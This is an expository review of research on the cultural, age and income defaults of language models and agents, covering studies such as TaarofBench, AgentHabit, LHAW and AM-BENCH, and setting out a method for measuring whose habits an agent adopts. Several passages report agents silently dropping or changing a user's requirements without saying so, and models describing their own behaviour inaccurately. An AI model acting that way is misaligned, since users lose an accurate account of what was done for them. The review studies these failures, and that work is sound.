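More recent studies give the model details about the user and measure how its answers change. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026), models recommended venues to users of different ages and incomes. Venues suggested to the highest-income users cost $13.30 more per transaction than those suggested to the lowest-income users, and venues suggested to the oldest users cost $12.10 more than those suggested to the youngest. Some of the income gap may be good service, since richer users can afford more, but the study concludes that the models also acted on expectations about what such people like. The age gap is harder to defend as a default, because a 70-year-old on a small pension would also get the more expensive venues.

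Age also affects tone. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) found that three models wrote much less formal messages to young adults than to older people. They used more words about innovation and energy for the young, and more about tradition and experience for the old. Inés would probably welcome some of this, because she wants her oldest guest addressed by title and surname. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested cases where personal preference conflicts with local custom, and found that models were slightly more likely to let younger people do as they like. When an older person was involved, the models more often cited respect and what is appropriate. The differences were modest, but they would all make a model less likely to use an older guest's first name when the guest prefers it.

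Income can change a model's answer even when it has little to do with the question. In *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), four models explained maths and science problems to students with different profiles, and all four gave more complex explanations to students from richer families, in both India and the United States. The gap was sometimes small. GPT-4o-mini explained one set of problems at a school grade level of 11.1 for high-income Indian students and 10.7 for low-income ones. But a family's income is a poor guide to whether a student can follow an explanation, and a student given the simpler version would not know that a more complex one existed.

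Models also make assumptions about social class. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o-mini had to assign a class to people of unspecified gender, and it made 82% middle class, 18% lower class and none upper class. This is consistent with a middle-class default, but the people were invented, and the model might assume something else about its own user.

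### Polite replies that break the rules

When Maryam said she wouldn't want to put anyone to any trouble, she was following the Persian courtesy of *taarof* and expected Inés to ask again. In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) tested whether models handle such exchanges properly, using 450 role-play scenarios called TaarofBench. About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof. In one, the model plays an employee in an Iranian office and should at first decline when the boss offers to bring coffee. The rest call for a direct reply. For example, a chief executive would seem disrespectful if they refused a traditional tea that an employee had brought to share at a meeting.

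The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text. They gave 30 of the scenarios to three groups of 11 people, including heritage speakers, who have a family connection to the language but usually grew up elsewhere.

| Share of suitable replies | Taarof expected | Direct reply expected |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 82% | 91% |
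| Heritage speakers | 60% | 87% |
| Non-Iranians | 42% | 82% |
| Five models, prompted in English | 34% to 42% | 76% to 93% |

The human groups were small, so their scores are rough, but the models clearly behaved more like the foreigners than like the Iranians. A model graded the replies against the expected behaviour, and its grades matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 50.

A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% did what Iranians would expect. In one scene, a professor offers a student the better chair, and the model, playing the student, thanks the professor and bows. By Iranian custom, the student should have insisted that the professor sit there. A developer who checked an agent's messages only for politeness would miss this kind of mistake.

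Translating the scenarios into Persian raised GPT-4o's score by 33 percentage points and DeepSeek's by 32, to 69%. Removing the words "in Iran" from the English versions made little difference to the larger models. They had evidently learned more about taarof than they applied in English, even when the scenario named the country. An agent might therefore understand Maryam's refusal if she wrote in Persian but strike her off the list if she wrote the same thing in English.

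GPT-4o met expectations 44% of the time when the other person was a woman and 31% when the other person was a man. Some correct replies gave bad reasons. In a restaurant scene, GPT-4o rightly insisted on paying, but its stated reason was that men customarily pay for the meal. The custom in that scene applies to both sexes, and the prompt didn't assign the model a male role.

Models can learn taarof fairly easily. Twelve examples in the prompt raised Llama 3's score on taarof scenarios from 37% to 58%. Training it on pairs of good and bad replies raised the score to 79%, close to that of native speakers. However, the training and test scenarios came from the same collection, so the result doesn't show that the model could handle a courtesy it had no written examples of.

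### A different manner in each language

Language also affects how a model treats its user. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) analysed 309,815 conversations in which people gave Claude a subjective task. The conversations were in 20 languages and came from two weeks in May, according to Tran's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (2026). Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, its replies expressed. The researchers then combined values that tend to occur together into four scales, and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

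Claude's responses differed most between languages on the scale from warmth to rigour. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more humour and more praise for people's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most willing to admit errors in Dutch. Anthropic points out that a business plan might therefore seem stronger or weaker depending on whether its owner asked for feedback in Hindi or in Russian.

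The four scales account for only about 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed. According to The Decoder, Anthropic tested the labelling for language bias but couldn't rule it out completely. Anthropic doesn't yet know what causes the differences or how much of the variation users want. More courteous phrasing in Arabic may well be good manners, but users of every language need to hear about the problems in a weak business plan.

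Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE questionnaires that psychologists use to compare cultures. The answers were more interdependent in Chinese than in English, putting the group ahead of the individual, and more holistic, explaining behaviour by its context instead of by personality. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) reports that a model asked in Chinese to choose an insurance slogan was more likely to recommend one about "your family's future" over one about "your future". Telling the models in English to play a Chinese person shifted their answers in the same direction.

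Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, dispute the finding. They object that Lu and colleagues used only 4 to 12 questions per task, even though they collected 100 answers to each measure in each language. Repeating a question gives a precise average for that question, but doesn't show that other questions would give the same result. Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 new items per experiment and ran them on eight newer models. They found no overall effect of language in any of their four main experiments, only scattered effects in individual models.

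Sun and Wang's experiment on how models explain behaviour also has a weakness, because its prompts in both languages told the model to answer as an average Chinese person. Lu and colleagues had found that this kind of instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so it could have hidden the difference Sun and Wang were looking for. Their other experiments don't appear to have this problem, and they make it unlikely that models switch between a consistent Chinese outlook and a consistent American one depending on the language, though language may still affect particular answers.

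As with taarof, the language of the message affected ChatGPT-4o's mental health advice more than the country named in it did. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, the model rated how likely it would be to recommend that a friend see a therapist. Its average rating was 81 when the message was in English and 72 when it was in Chinese. Whether the friend lived in China or the United States made no significant difference.

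### Imitating a country's norms

In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o's judgements of social norms using the plots of 80 films from the United States, China, India and Iran. GPT-4o and people from each country wrote down rules that the plots brought to mind, such as "It is bad to work all of the time". Other people from those countries rated GPT-4o's rules as more generic than the human ones but about as accurate, with a small gap in accuracy for China.

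The researchers then had GPT-4o rate how accurate such rules were, first with no background and then as someone from each country. They compared the ratings using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The ratings GPT-4o gave with no background were closest to those it gave as an American (0.12), followed by Iranian (0.20), Indian (0.24) and Chinese (0.33).

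Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's default judgements align best with American norms. But GPT-4o produced both the default ratings and the national ratings they were compared with, so the measured distance to China depends on how well the model imitates Chinese people. It imitated them poorly on the rule that working all the time is bad. With no background given, GPT-4o nearly always agreed with the rule. When answering as a Chinese person, it disagreed in most of its 30 replies, while the handful of real Chinese annotators moderately agreed. Those annotators were living in English-speaking countries, which may have affected their views, but Liu and colleagues also mention that younger people in China have pushed back against working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week.

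The study didn't test scheduling, but an agent that relied on the same stereotype might offer a Chinese user a meeting at 8 p.m. on a Saturday, an evening it would have left free under the supposedly American default.

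## Do agents ask, state their assumption, or guess silently?

If an agent assumes that a Chinese user is free for a meeting at 8 p.m. on a Saturday, the harm depends on whether it checks with the user first. Checking takes a few seconds, but if the agent sends the invitations without comment, the user may have to apologise to everyone who received one.

### Six responses to a missing detail

The table shows what an agent could do if Inés doesn't say what time she wants dinner.

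| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Look it up | The agent sees in her calendar that her last five dinners with friends began at 9:30 |
| Ask | It asks what time she would like and waits for the reply |
| State an assumption | It tells her that it will book 7 p.m. unless she objects |
| Assume silently | It books 7 p.m. and tells her only the restaurant's name |
| Offer several versions | It finds tables at 7, 8:30 and 9:30 and lists all three |
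| Decline | It tells her that it can't book without a time |

Agents can also combine these approaches, for example by drafting the invitation while they wait for the user to tell them the time. Looking up the answer saves the user the most trouble, but it only works if the agent has access to the answer.

Offering several versions works well in a written answer, because the user can skip the ones that don't apply. In an example from *AgentHabit*, a parent wants to limit a child's tablet use. Claude asked which device the child had, while GPT gave instructions for several devices. When the agent has to make a booking, offering a list of times is still a way of asking, because the user has to choose one.

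### What agents do on everyday tasks

For *AgentHabit*, researchers in Seoul prepared 86 tasks based on categories of real requests to Claude, including travel planning, scheduling, and gifts and weddings. They ran 18 models three times on each task, for 4,644 runs in total. The agents could search the web, run code and ask the user questions. GPT-5.6 Sol played the user and revealed some facts about the user's situation only if the agent asked for them.

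The researchers described 23 aspects of the agent's behaviour in each run, such as how often it searched the web and how it admitted mistakes. To assess how the agent handled missing information, a model judge found the first missing fact that could change the result, then labelled the agent's first response to that gap. The researchers didn't tell the judge which model had produced the run, and they had it label every run three times. In a check on 17 runs, the judge agreed with the majority in 84% of the cases where at least two of three human annotators chose the same label. All three chose the same label only 47% of the time.

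When they lacked a detail, the larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models often guessed silently. Across 14 of the 18 models, agents stated an assumption in an average of 35.5% of these cases. A silent assumption can cost the user money even when the agent only gives advice. For example, a user who relies on public transport might book a hotel based on a travel plan, then discover that the plan assumes a car.

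The families differed in much the same way when a user's requirements conflicted. If no restaurant near Tom could serve a nut-free dinner for under $30 a head, most GPT and Claude models would probably tell him so and suggest an alternative. Qwen's models, and especially Google's, were more likely to break or change one of the requirements without clearly telling the user.

These habits are fairly stable. When a model's profile on nine of the tasks was compared with profiles from the other 77, the closest match came from the same family 99% of the time. But Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved very differently from each other, so the brand alone doesn't always predict how a model will behave.

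A user can't find out these habits by asking the model. When 14 models answered a multiple-choice questionnaire about their typical behaviour, their most frequent answer matched their most common behaviour on only about half of the 23 aspects, compared with a third for random answers. The models chose "states its assumptions" in 62% of their answers about missing information, but did this in only 35.5% of actual runs. In 91% of their answers about asking questions, they said they asked the user both before and after giving a first answer, but they did so in only 16% of runs.

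### Whether prompting or training changes the habit

The same researchers tried to change the behaviour of two of Google's open models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B, by adding an instruction to the system prompt. They always instructed the model to do what it did least often, so that any change would be easier to see. When information was missing, the rarest response was to leave out the part of the answer that depended on it. Instructing the models to do this raised its frequency from 1.6% to 11.6% in the larger model and had no effect on the smaller one.

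That result concerns only omission, and prompting had a much larger effect on whether the models asked questions. When a separate instruction told them to ask one question before their first answer and another afterwards, the share of runs in which they did both rose from about 6% to 53% in the larger model and 62% in the smaller one. So getting a model to ask questions is fairly easy, although this doesn't show that it asks about the right things. The researchers didn't test an instruction to state assumptions, which would have been most useful to a developer worried about silent guesses.

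Training had less effect. The researchers trained Gemma 4 12B on 258 runs by Claude Opus 5, the model whose behaviour differed most from Gemma's. They trained one version to imitate Opus and another to prefer Opus's runs to Gemma's own. On a scale where 1 means identical behaviour, Gemma's similarity to Opus was 0.604 before training, 0.601 after imitation and 0.607 after preference training. In handling missing information, both versions became less like Opus, though this could be chance. The training was light, with only 27 rounds of updates for the imitation version, so a developer with more data might still succeed.

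The biggest limitation of *AgentHabit* for this topic is that its agents wrote answers and plans but didn't book or send anything. A model that lists its assumptions at the top of a travel plan might not mention them before it books the trip.

### Agents that don't notice the gap

Deep research agents search the web at length and then write a report with citations. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested how these agents respond to vague questions. To find out what people leave out, they had three junior researchers use one such agent for two weeks and rewrite any question that got an unsatisfactory answer. Of 203 rewritten questions, 176 added information missing from the original. The missing information included the scope, such as the period or place, in 45% of these cases, a precise term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

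Wen and colleagues then used a model to remove the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing test sets. They gave the resulting 1,922 vaguer questions to three agents without warning them that anything might be missing. A model sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of having noticed the gap. On a sample of 192 responses, the model's labels matched human labels almost perfectly.

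The table shows results for questions with all three kinds of detail removed, averaged over the three test sets and weighted by the number of questions in each.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 1% | 17% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 16% | 12% | 72% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1% | 10% | 89% |

The agents asked even less often when only one kind of detail was missing. No agent asked in more than 1.7% of its runs on any test set when only the scope was removed, and the highest rate was 2.1% when only the preferences were removed. These are the details that matter most for everyday requests, where users typically leave out the place and their own tastes.

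Wen and colleagues graded every answer by what the original, complete question called for. When all the details were missing, scores fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the test set. Removing only the preferences usually had a much smaller effect.

In one example, the complete question was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without any mention of the operation, the agent wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. That answer might have been good for someone asking about those patients. Vaguer questions didn't make the agents' citations less accurate, so a user can't spot the problem by checking the sources.

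The search terms suggest where the agents got the missing details. When questions were vaguer, fewer of the words in the agents' searches came from the user, and more could not be traced to the user, earlier searches or the documents they had found. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were relying more on what they had learned in training, which is how a prior would affect the result.

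Answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from unaware agents in three of the four conditions, but stating the assumption may not be the cause. Wen and colleagues point out that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, and a large gap is harder to fill correctly. The comparison also covers only the first answer. The main benefit of stating an assumption is that the user can then correct it, and the study had no user to do this.

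### Giving the agent a way to ask

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, gave agents a tool for asking the user questions. They chose tasks that the agents could usually do from three existing tests, which covered office work in a simulated software company, repairs to real code, and the use of various online tools. They deleted one or two pieces of information from each request, such as a file name or a cut-off date, then ran agents on the results to see which deletions mattered. This gave them 285 incomplete tasks. A simulated user knew the original request and answered questions about the deleted parts.

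The table shows the results for the 100 online-tool tasks. A model succeeded on a task if at least one of its three attempts did. Newer versions have replaced all five models.

| Model | Runs with a question | Success without the tool | Success with it | Points gained per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |
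| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |

The last column shows the gain in success divided by the number of questions the model asked over all its runs. Sonnet gained 32 percentage points from 186 questions, or 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points but asked nearly 500 questions, so it would have interrupted its user far more often for the same benefit.

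The rates in the "Runs with a question" column may be too high. Sonnet asked 186 questions, an average of 1.11 in each run where it asked any, so it asked in about 168 of its 300 runs, or 56% instead of 73%. Even 56% is far above the rates for the deep research agents. A tool labelled for asking questions probably reminds the agent that it can ask, and Pu and colleagues deliberately included many gaps that agents couldn't get past on their own.

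Asking didn't fully make up for the missing details. Opus succeeded on all 100 tasks when the requests were complete, but on 78 when it had to ask for what was missing. Some of the questions were poor, most often because they combined several questions into one. Pu and colleagues' model judge also found unnecessary questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included questions.

An agent may also ask more or fewer questions depending on what it is told about the user. Pu and colleagues repeated Sonnet's 300 runs with an extra note in the system prompt. Sonnet asked 266 questions when the note described the user as waiting to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive who shouldn't be disturbed over minor details. The 142 extra questions raised the share of task steps it completed correctly by about nine percentage points. Agents can therefore adjust how much they ask, but the right amount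 depends on how serious a mistake would be and how patient the user is.

In some trials, Pu and colleagues also replaced a detail with a vague phrase, such as "the file" or "an appropriate color", instead of deleting it. Agents often responded with a confident but incorrect assumption, whereas deleting the detail seemed to make the gap easier to notice. Everyday requests are full of such vague phrases. "A good place" and "in the morning" sound like instructions, so an agent can act on them without noticing that it has chosen a price and an hour.

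### Which gaps prompt a question

How often agents ask depends heavily on what kind of detail is missing. For *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete. In the others, the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the restrictions (such as which files the agent must not open) were either ambiguous or missing. They ran each version three times with every combination of five models and four harnesses, the software that decides what information a model receives and runs its tools, for a total of 20,160 runs.

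| What was unclear | Agent asked | Finished the task | Finished within the restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 77% | 77% |
| Goal, ambiguous | 13% | 26% | 25% |
| Goal, missing | 32% | 14% | 13% |
| Context, ambiguous | 12% | 30% | 28% |
| Context, missing | 16% | 21% | 19% |
| Restrictions, ambiguous | 6% | 72% | 34% |
| Restrictions, missing | 5% | 78% | 0% |

Agents asked most often when the goal was missing, because they had nothing to start on. They asked least when a restriction was missing, because the request looked complete and they could finish the job. This fits Minsky's point that an empty slot prompts a question, while a slot with a plausible default doesn't. Cultural defaults tend to work like the missing restrictions, which suggests that agents will rarely ask about them. If a user says "Book dinner for four on Friday" without mentioning that one guest doesn't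 eat pork, an agent can book a table and report success without ever noticing that there was something to ask.

The zero in the last row is harsh, because nobody had told the agents about the restrictions they had to obey. But it shows that a finished task can be misleading. Agents completed slightly more tasks with the restrictions missing than with full instructions, and every one of those extra completions broke a rule.

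Huang and colleagues didn't answer the agents' questions, so a run in which the agent stopped to ask usually counted as unfinished. To estimate how much answers would have helped, they replaced the result of each such run with the same agent's average result under full instructions. The success rate would then rise from 13% to 37% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3% when the restrictions were missing. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that one question would get the agent all the missing information.

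Some agents stopped without asking for help. With GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, 112 of 141 runs with a missing goal ended with the task unfinished but no rules broken. The agent had asked a question in 55 of those runs. A user would find it hard to tell the other 57 from a technical failure.

How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Averaged over the six incomplete versions and all five models, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the harness NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. The standard deviation between harnesses was 7.4 percentage points, almost twice the 3.9 points between models. Much of the spread between harnesses comes from NullClaw alone, so a different set of four harnesses might have shown a smaller difference.

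This is consistent with the stable family habits in *AgentHabit*, because *AgentHabit* ran every model with the same system prompt and tools. But those habits may not carry over to a commercial product. If Tom's booking app and his email assistant run on the same model, one may ask him about every missing detail while the other never asks.

### Looking it up instead

Agents don't always need to ask, because some missing details are already in the user's files or settings. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested whether agents find such details, using 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone in which the agent couldn't ask the user anything. An agent could discover each unstated requirement by checking the phone before it acted.

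In one scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that they can each listen to a podcast with one earbud. The phone is set to play different sound in each ear, with the volume balance far to the right. A good agent checks the settings, sends the same sound to both earbuds, centres the balance and restarts the podcast, which pauses when the sound setting changes. An agent that only connects the AirPods does what the user said, but one listener will hardly hear anything.

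GPT-5.2-pro had the best score, 48.3%, and met 72.7% of the individual requirements on average. Gemma 3n E4B, a small open model, had the lowest score, 4.9%. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5 scored 44.9%, GPT-5.1 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%. Letting models think for longer raised their scores by 1.5 percentage points at most.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined what went wrong in 156 partly successful runs. Agents often acted without first looking for relevant information, such as a calendar conflict. They also turned on the main feature but missed related settings, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. These failures are probably less common on easier, everyday tasks, but they show that agents can miss information they have access to because they don't look for it.

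Looking things up seems to work better in programming. In Pu and colleagues' code-repair tasks, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 79% of the tasks with or without a tool for asking questions, and it asked in 11% of runs when it had the tool. The surrounding code presumably supplied much of the missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% without the tool to 91% with it, so evidently some useful answers weren't in the code or GPT-5.2 hadn't found them.

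When the information isn't available, or the agent doesn't look for it, the agent's guess can do damage. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents vague instructions for running software systems. The agents changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary 56% to 68% of the time.

An everyday agent falls somewhere between these cases. Inés's calendar may well show when she usually has dinner with friends, but it probably doesn't show whether her oldest guest minds being called by their first name.

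### What happens with real users

Most users in these tests were simulated or absent, and a real person may be less patient than a language model. Approval rates give some idea of how people respond when an agent stops to ask. According to Anthropic figures cited by Ji and colleagues, users of the programming agent Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue and has introduced a mode that asks less often.

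When an agent requests permission, it has already decided what to do and needs only a yes or no, so the request isn't a clarifying question. But the figure matters for stated assumptions, because they often reach the user as requests for permission too. If Inés gets into the habit of pressing "approve", she may approve a 7 p.m. table without reading the time, and so miss the mistake even though the agent stated its assumption.

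In Anthropic's traffic, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, but a person can be involved without the agent asking anything. Neither number measures how often agents stop to ask real users about a missing detail.

The three researchers in the study by Wen and colleagues were real users, and their experience suggests what happens when an agent doesn't ask. They had to read each report, work out why it wasn't what they wanted and write a new question from scratch.

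### Whose habits fill the gap

These studies measure how agents handle a missing detail, but they reveal little about whose habits agents assume when they fill it in. *AgentHabit* varied the simulated users' writing style, including their fluency and politeness, but kept the same user for each task, so it couldn't compare how an agent treats the same request from a Spaniard and an American. Wen and colleagues removed places from some questions, but they recorded whether the agent noticed, not which country it assumed. Most tasks in the studies by Pu and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues have one correct result, whoever is asking. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that their unstated requirements may not represent what people of different cultures and ages expect.

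As a result, an agent could do well in all these tests and still serve some users much worse than others. Suppose an agent always assumes an early dinner and says so before booking. In the invented example where 70% of users in one country and 20% in another want an early table, 30% of users in the first country would have to correct the agent, compared with 80% in the second.

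## How can one test whose defaults an agent adopts?

To find out how often each group of users would have to correct an agent, a tester needs data on both what the agent does when a request leaves out a detail and what people in each group would have chosen. For example, if an agent books most dinners for 7 p.m., the tester must know when Americans and Spaniards would have booked to see that this default looks American.

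### Setting up the test

A good test request omits a detail that people differ on and that matters if the agent gets it wrong. "Book dinner for four on Friday" works because it leaves out the hour, and a table at the wrong hour can spoil the evening. The font of an invitation would be a poor choice of detail because few guests would notice it.

The booking site needs to be designed as carefully as the request. If the form opens with 7 p.m. already filled in, an agent that leaves it alone will appear to have American habits. Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they wrote 130 underspecified phone tasks for *iPrefBench*. For details that only the user knew, they tried to choose a right answer that differed from the app's pre-filled value, so that an agent couldn't easily succeed by accepting that value. A test of whose defaults an agent adopts has no single right answer,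 so the simplest solution is to leave the field blank. The restaurant should also have tables free at every hour, or the agent's choice will partly reflect availability.

Next, the tester asks people from each group to fill in the same form for themselves. With 100 people per group, a result of 45% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is small enough to detect large differences.

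Models are bad at guessing what people in each country would choose, so their guesses are a cheaper but poor substitute for asking people. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares model estimates with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours were in each of 10 situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average ratings. Their estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimated and real ratings across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33. The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviours such as talking or reading a newspaper, which are closer to the habits that matter for a dinner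 booking.

Comparing a model's defaults with its own guesses about each society, rather than with real survey answers, can change the conclusion. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But when the researchers compared the same ratings with the real survey answers, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest, depending on the model. The models' defaults were closer to their own estimates of American answers than to the answers Americans gave. This weakens Liu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's default judgements are closest to American norms, because that finding rested on the same kind of comparison.

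The tester then gives the agent the request many times with no added cues, starting afresh each time. Next, the tester repeats the runs with one cue added, such as a Spanish phone number or a calendar set to Madrid time, and keeps everything else the same. Cues can range from faint to obvious, as they do in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*. No test is completely free of cues, because the request has to be in some language, and even a form that offers "18:00" instead of "6 p.m." suggests a country that uses the 24-hour clock.

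For each run, the tester records the hour the agent entered, what it told the user, and which came first. The tester can't tell from the action alone whether the agent asked or guessed. In *iPrefBench*, Kimi K3 asked about 16% of the details that only the user could supply, but it met 39% of the criteria that depended on them. The two percentages are averaged differently, but Kimi probably guessed some of the answers correctly. If an agent asks what time the user wants, the tester can count that as a separate result, then reply "whatever you think is best" and record the hour the agent picks.

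### Measuring the distance

Suppose the agent books dinner for 18:00 in 30% of runs, for 19:00 in 60% and for 20:00 in 10%, and never for 21:00. The table compares these bookings with the choices of two invented populations.

| Hour | Agent | Population A | Population B | Agent's gap from A | Agent's gap from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 30% | 35% | 0% | 5 | 30 |
| 19:00 | 60% | 45% | 5% | 15 | 55 |
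| 20:00 | 10% | 15% | 35% | 5 | 25 |
| 21:00 | 0% | 5% | 60% | 5 | 60 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30 | 170 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of these gaps, ½ Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|, where pᵢ is the agent's share for option i and qᵢ is the population's share. The factor of ½ is needed because each misplaced run counts twice, once at the hour with too many runs and once at the hour with too few. A distance of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means they have no option in common.

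The agent's distance from population A is 0.30/2 = 0.15, and its distance from B is 1.70/2 = 0.85. This means 15% of its bookings would have to move to another hour to match A, and 85% to match B. Without any cue, this agent's defaults are much closer to A's.

A small distance can easily arise by chance. Even an agent that drew its bookings at random from A's exact distribution would show an average distance of about 0.14 after 20 runs and about 0.06 after 100. So a distance of 0.15 after 20 runs is little evidence of a real difference, though 0.85 would be far too large to be chance. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses a permutation test to separate real differences from chance, and the same method works here. The tester pools the agent's bookings with the people's choices, shuffles the labels that show which is which, and recalculates the distance,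 repeating this thousands of times. If the shuffled data seldom produce a distance as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Total variation distance also ignores how far apart the options are, so it treats a booking three hours early the same as one an hour early. For times and prices, the tester can also measure how far, on average, the agent's bookings would have to move to match a population's choices. In the example, this is 12 minutes for population A and 1 hour 45 minutes for B. For unordered options, such as cuisines, total variation distance is enough. For facts such as emergency numbers, where each country has a right answer, Mor-Lan and colleagues' US-bias score is a better fit.

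### Matching a population or serving a user

An agent's bookings can match a population's preferences perfectly overall and still be at the wrong hour for most of the people in it. The table compares the agent above with three others. The last two columns give each agent's chance of picking the hour that a random member of each population wants.

| Agent | Distance from A | Distance from B | Right for a user in A | Right for a user in B |
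|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 0.15 | 0.85 | 39% | 6.5% |
| Copies A's distribution | 0 | 0.75 | 35% | 10.5% |
| Always books 19:00 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 45% | 5% |
| Copies an equal mix of A and B | 0.375 | 0.375 | 23% | 29.5% |

The agent that copies A's distribution books the right hour for only 35% of A's users, because it chooses at random and each user wants one particular hour. An agent that always books 19:00 is much farther from A but suits 45% of A's users, the most any agent can without knowing more about them. The last agent suits fewer than a third of the users in either population, although its equal distance from both might look fair.

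The distance therefore shows whose habits an agent's choices resemble, but a developer shouldn't try to reduce it to zero. The last two columns better indicate how well the agent serves people. A tester should report both separately for each group, because an average over all users would hide the difference between 39% and 6.5%.

### What else can move the numbers

As in the experiments by Żatuchin and Wong, a tester has to vary the language and the user's location separately, for example by sending requests in English and Spanish from both Madrid and Chicago. Eriksson and colleagues crossed four societies with four languages. Prompts in other languages made the models' estimates differ more between societies, but the extra differences brought the estimates closer to the survey in only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia made a particularly clean comparison because people in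 both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the real difference between them in English or Arabic.

An average over countries can also hide the effect of language. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), models scored 47.5% on average for cultural sensitivity in both English and local languages. But they scored 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points higher in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and 1.3 to 4.2 points higher in English for Turkey, South Korea, India and Japan. These are small differences in seven countries, so the regional pattern may not hold elsewhere.

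Naming the user's country is a different test from implying it. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compared English questions that stated the cultural context with questions in the local language that didn't, and stating the context produced more stereotypical answers. If a tester writes "I'm Spanish", the agent may make a very late booking because of a stereotype it wouldn't have applied if the only clue were a Spanish phone number.

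A commercial product's hidden system prompt can also change the result, and even its tone can matter. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models ten questions from international values surveys. They used the answers to place each model on a map that arranges countries by how traditional they are and how much they value self-expression. When the system prompt's tone changed from neutral to friendly or combative, Mistral-7B moved by up to 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between real countries, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.1.

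A tester can check for hidden instructions by sending the same requests through the public product and through the developer's programming interface, where the tester writes the system prompt. If the bookings differ, the cause is probably in the product, not the model.

Nguyen and Ahmad also measured how much a model's answers changed for reasons unrelated to culture. They repeated each question with 10 random seeds, which change the chance element in a model's replies, and with 30 versions of the system prompt. They then added the standard deviations from these two sources and divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences researchers want to interpret. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question they could score, and the highest was 5.56.

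This measure depends on which models are compared, since the same amount of noise would look worse in a group of similar models. Some broad findings held despite the noise. With a neutral prompt, all ten models that gave enough answers fell in the self-expression half of the map, which is consistent with earlier evidence of a Western lean. A single model's precise position is much less reliable. For a test of dinner bookings, this means wording the request in a dozen natural ways and checking that the distances stay about the same.

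Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 multiple-choice opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, but Arunasalam and colleagues found similar effects of option order in everyday tasks.

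Forcing a choice can also make a model appear to have a preference it doesn't have. An earlier study had models choose between outcomes, such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. When Khan and colleagues let a model answer that it was indifferent, the study's main findings didn't hold.

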